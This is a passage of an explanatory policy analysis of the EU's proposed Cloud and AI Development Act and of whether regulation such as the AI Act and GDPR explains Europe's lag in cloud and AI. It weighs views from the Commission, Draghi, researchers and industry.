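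CMS's *Balancing sovereignty and innovation*, a law firm's analysis, argues that the rules should focus less on "the passport of the provider" and more on whether customers keep practical, legal and technical control. It also warns that ownership tests could spread from the public sector into finance and healthcare. The first point is a good one for confidentiality, because a customer that holds its own encryption keys can keep its data from an American provider. It is weaker for continuity, since Anthropic wanted to keep serving its customers in June but couldn't because of its nationality.

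CADA's general preference for European suppliers is fairly mild. Public bodies buying innovative cloud services or AI systems would have to give some credit for a bidder's contribution to the European technology industry, but this criterion must be "ancillary and not decisive". A European bid could win a close contest, but not one in which it was clearly worse. Buyers could also accept foreign hardware where no European equivalent was feasible.

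*The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), by Irion and Open Future's Zuzanna Warso, concludes that the act is "likely to preserve the status quo". They object that it treats dependence as an information-security risk. Officials would check whether a service could leak data or stop working, but might never ask whether the public sector as a whole relied on too few suppliers. The Commission wants European providers to double their share of the cloud market to 30% by 2035, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*. If most public contracts remain open to the current leaders, it is unclear where the extra customers would come from.

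The Commission has also not shown that the benefits are worth the cost. Its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the analysis behind proposed laws, rejected the impact assessment twice in early 2026. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2026) records that the first version's benefit-cost ratios were "not plausible". The second version still appeared to overestimate the benefits and left out some of the cost of migrating to new systems. The Board approved a third version in May, but asked officials to give migration costs more prominence and to discuss how representative their assumptions about the four levels were. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026) still concludes that benefits would exceed costs. That may be true for a defence ministry, but there is little evidence that it is true for the public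 sector as a whole.

### Does regulation explain Europe's lag?

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made the most influential complaint about regulation in his 2024 report on European competitiveness. He counted about 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and argued that they burdened young companies most. But he also blamed expensive energy, weak investment and a divided single market, and wanted Europe to keep its own capacity in areas such as security and encryption. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025), researchers broadly share his aims but disagree about how to turn digital technology into economic growth.

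France had made a narrower complaint in 2023, during the final negotiations on the AI Act. Together with Germany and Italy, it wanted developers of general-purpose models to follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. Macron warned that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced. Mistral was then only a few months old, so the worry was understandable. The final law included binding duties but made some of them lighter for open-source models.

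European cloud providers lost about half their market share between 2017 and 2022. The AI Act became law two years later, and its duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, so the timing doesn't fit the claim that the act caused the lag. The GDPR is a more plausible cause, since it took effect in 2018. American companies also had to follow it in Europe, but large companies can afford more lawyers, so it may have helped them against smaller rivals. Nobody has measured how much of the lost share this explains. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board complained in its first opinion that Commission officials had not established the root causes of the industry's problems.

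Capital looks like a larger obstacle than regulation for European AI developers, given Europe's small share of the world's venture capital funds. Repealing the AI Act would not by itself give more computing power to a company that trains its flagship model on 10 megawatts. Lighter rules might attract some investors, but they would not create large European pension funds willing to back risky companies.

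Energy and planning hold back data centres more directly. The European Commission's *The future of EU cloud policy* (2025) lists long and unpredictable permitting, difficult access to energy and fragmented local rules as barriers to new capacity. Draghi found that European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. OpenAI cited both energy costs and regulation when it paused its data centre in Britain, which is outside the EU.

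Regulation is part of the problem, but planning law and differences between countries probably matter more than the AI Act. CADA's explanatory text says that European cloud providers struggle to expand partly because governments apply different standards of trustworthiness when they buy cloud services. A small provider in Lyon may have to prove its security again to sell to a ministry in Warsaw. A single EU rule could reduce that burden, so the number of laws alone doesn't show how much regulation holds European companies back.

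AI adoption varies too much within the EU for EU law to be the main explanation. In Eurostat's 2025 survey, about 20% of companies with at least ten employees used AI, but the share ranged from more than 40% in Denmark to about 5% in Romania. The GDPR and the AI Act apply in both countries. Differences in skills, company size and digital infrastructure seem more likely causes, although uncertainty about EU rules could still slow adoption everywhere.

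The EU has decided to relax the AI Act through amendments that came out of the Commission's Digital Omnibus. The Council gave them final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Parliament put up little resistance at first. Its first draft report made only minor changes to the proposal, according to Agence Europe's *Revision of AI Act*.

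The most important dispute concerned high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Commission wanted the obligations for these systems to start once it had adopted tools to help companies comply. Parliament's draft instead set fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, as European Outdoor Group's *Publication of the IMCO-LIBE draft report and amendments on the AI Omnibus* explains. The final text may differ. Fixed dates make it easier for companies to plan, but a delay would mainly help businesses that build or use high-risk systems. It would do little for a developer like Mistral, whose general-purpose models come under other parts of the act.

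Supporters of regulation reply that clear rules can create demand by giving customers a reason to trust a product. This is plausible for cloud services, which many providers already advertise as "sovereign". The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the Technological Sovereignty Package* calls such claims misleading without a common framework. A hospital can't easily inspect a provider's ownership, software and legal exposure, but it could check whether the provider had passed an audit. Cloud providers told the Commission they supported the audits for this reason, and one audit valid across the EU would also save them money.

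The GDPR's record suggests that trust alone won't bring European companies many customers. In CADA's financial statement, the Commission acknowledges that privacy enforcement pushed public bodies and providers towards stronger contracts and tighter data transfer rules, but "produced compliance solutions rather than concrete changes". Weak enforcement in Ireland may partly explain this. But public bodies also stayed with American providers because switching was expensive and the alternatives often offered less, and an audit certificate would not by itself solve either problem.
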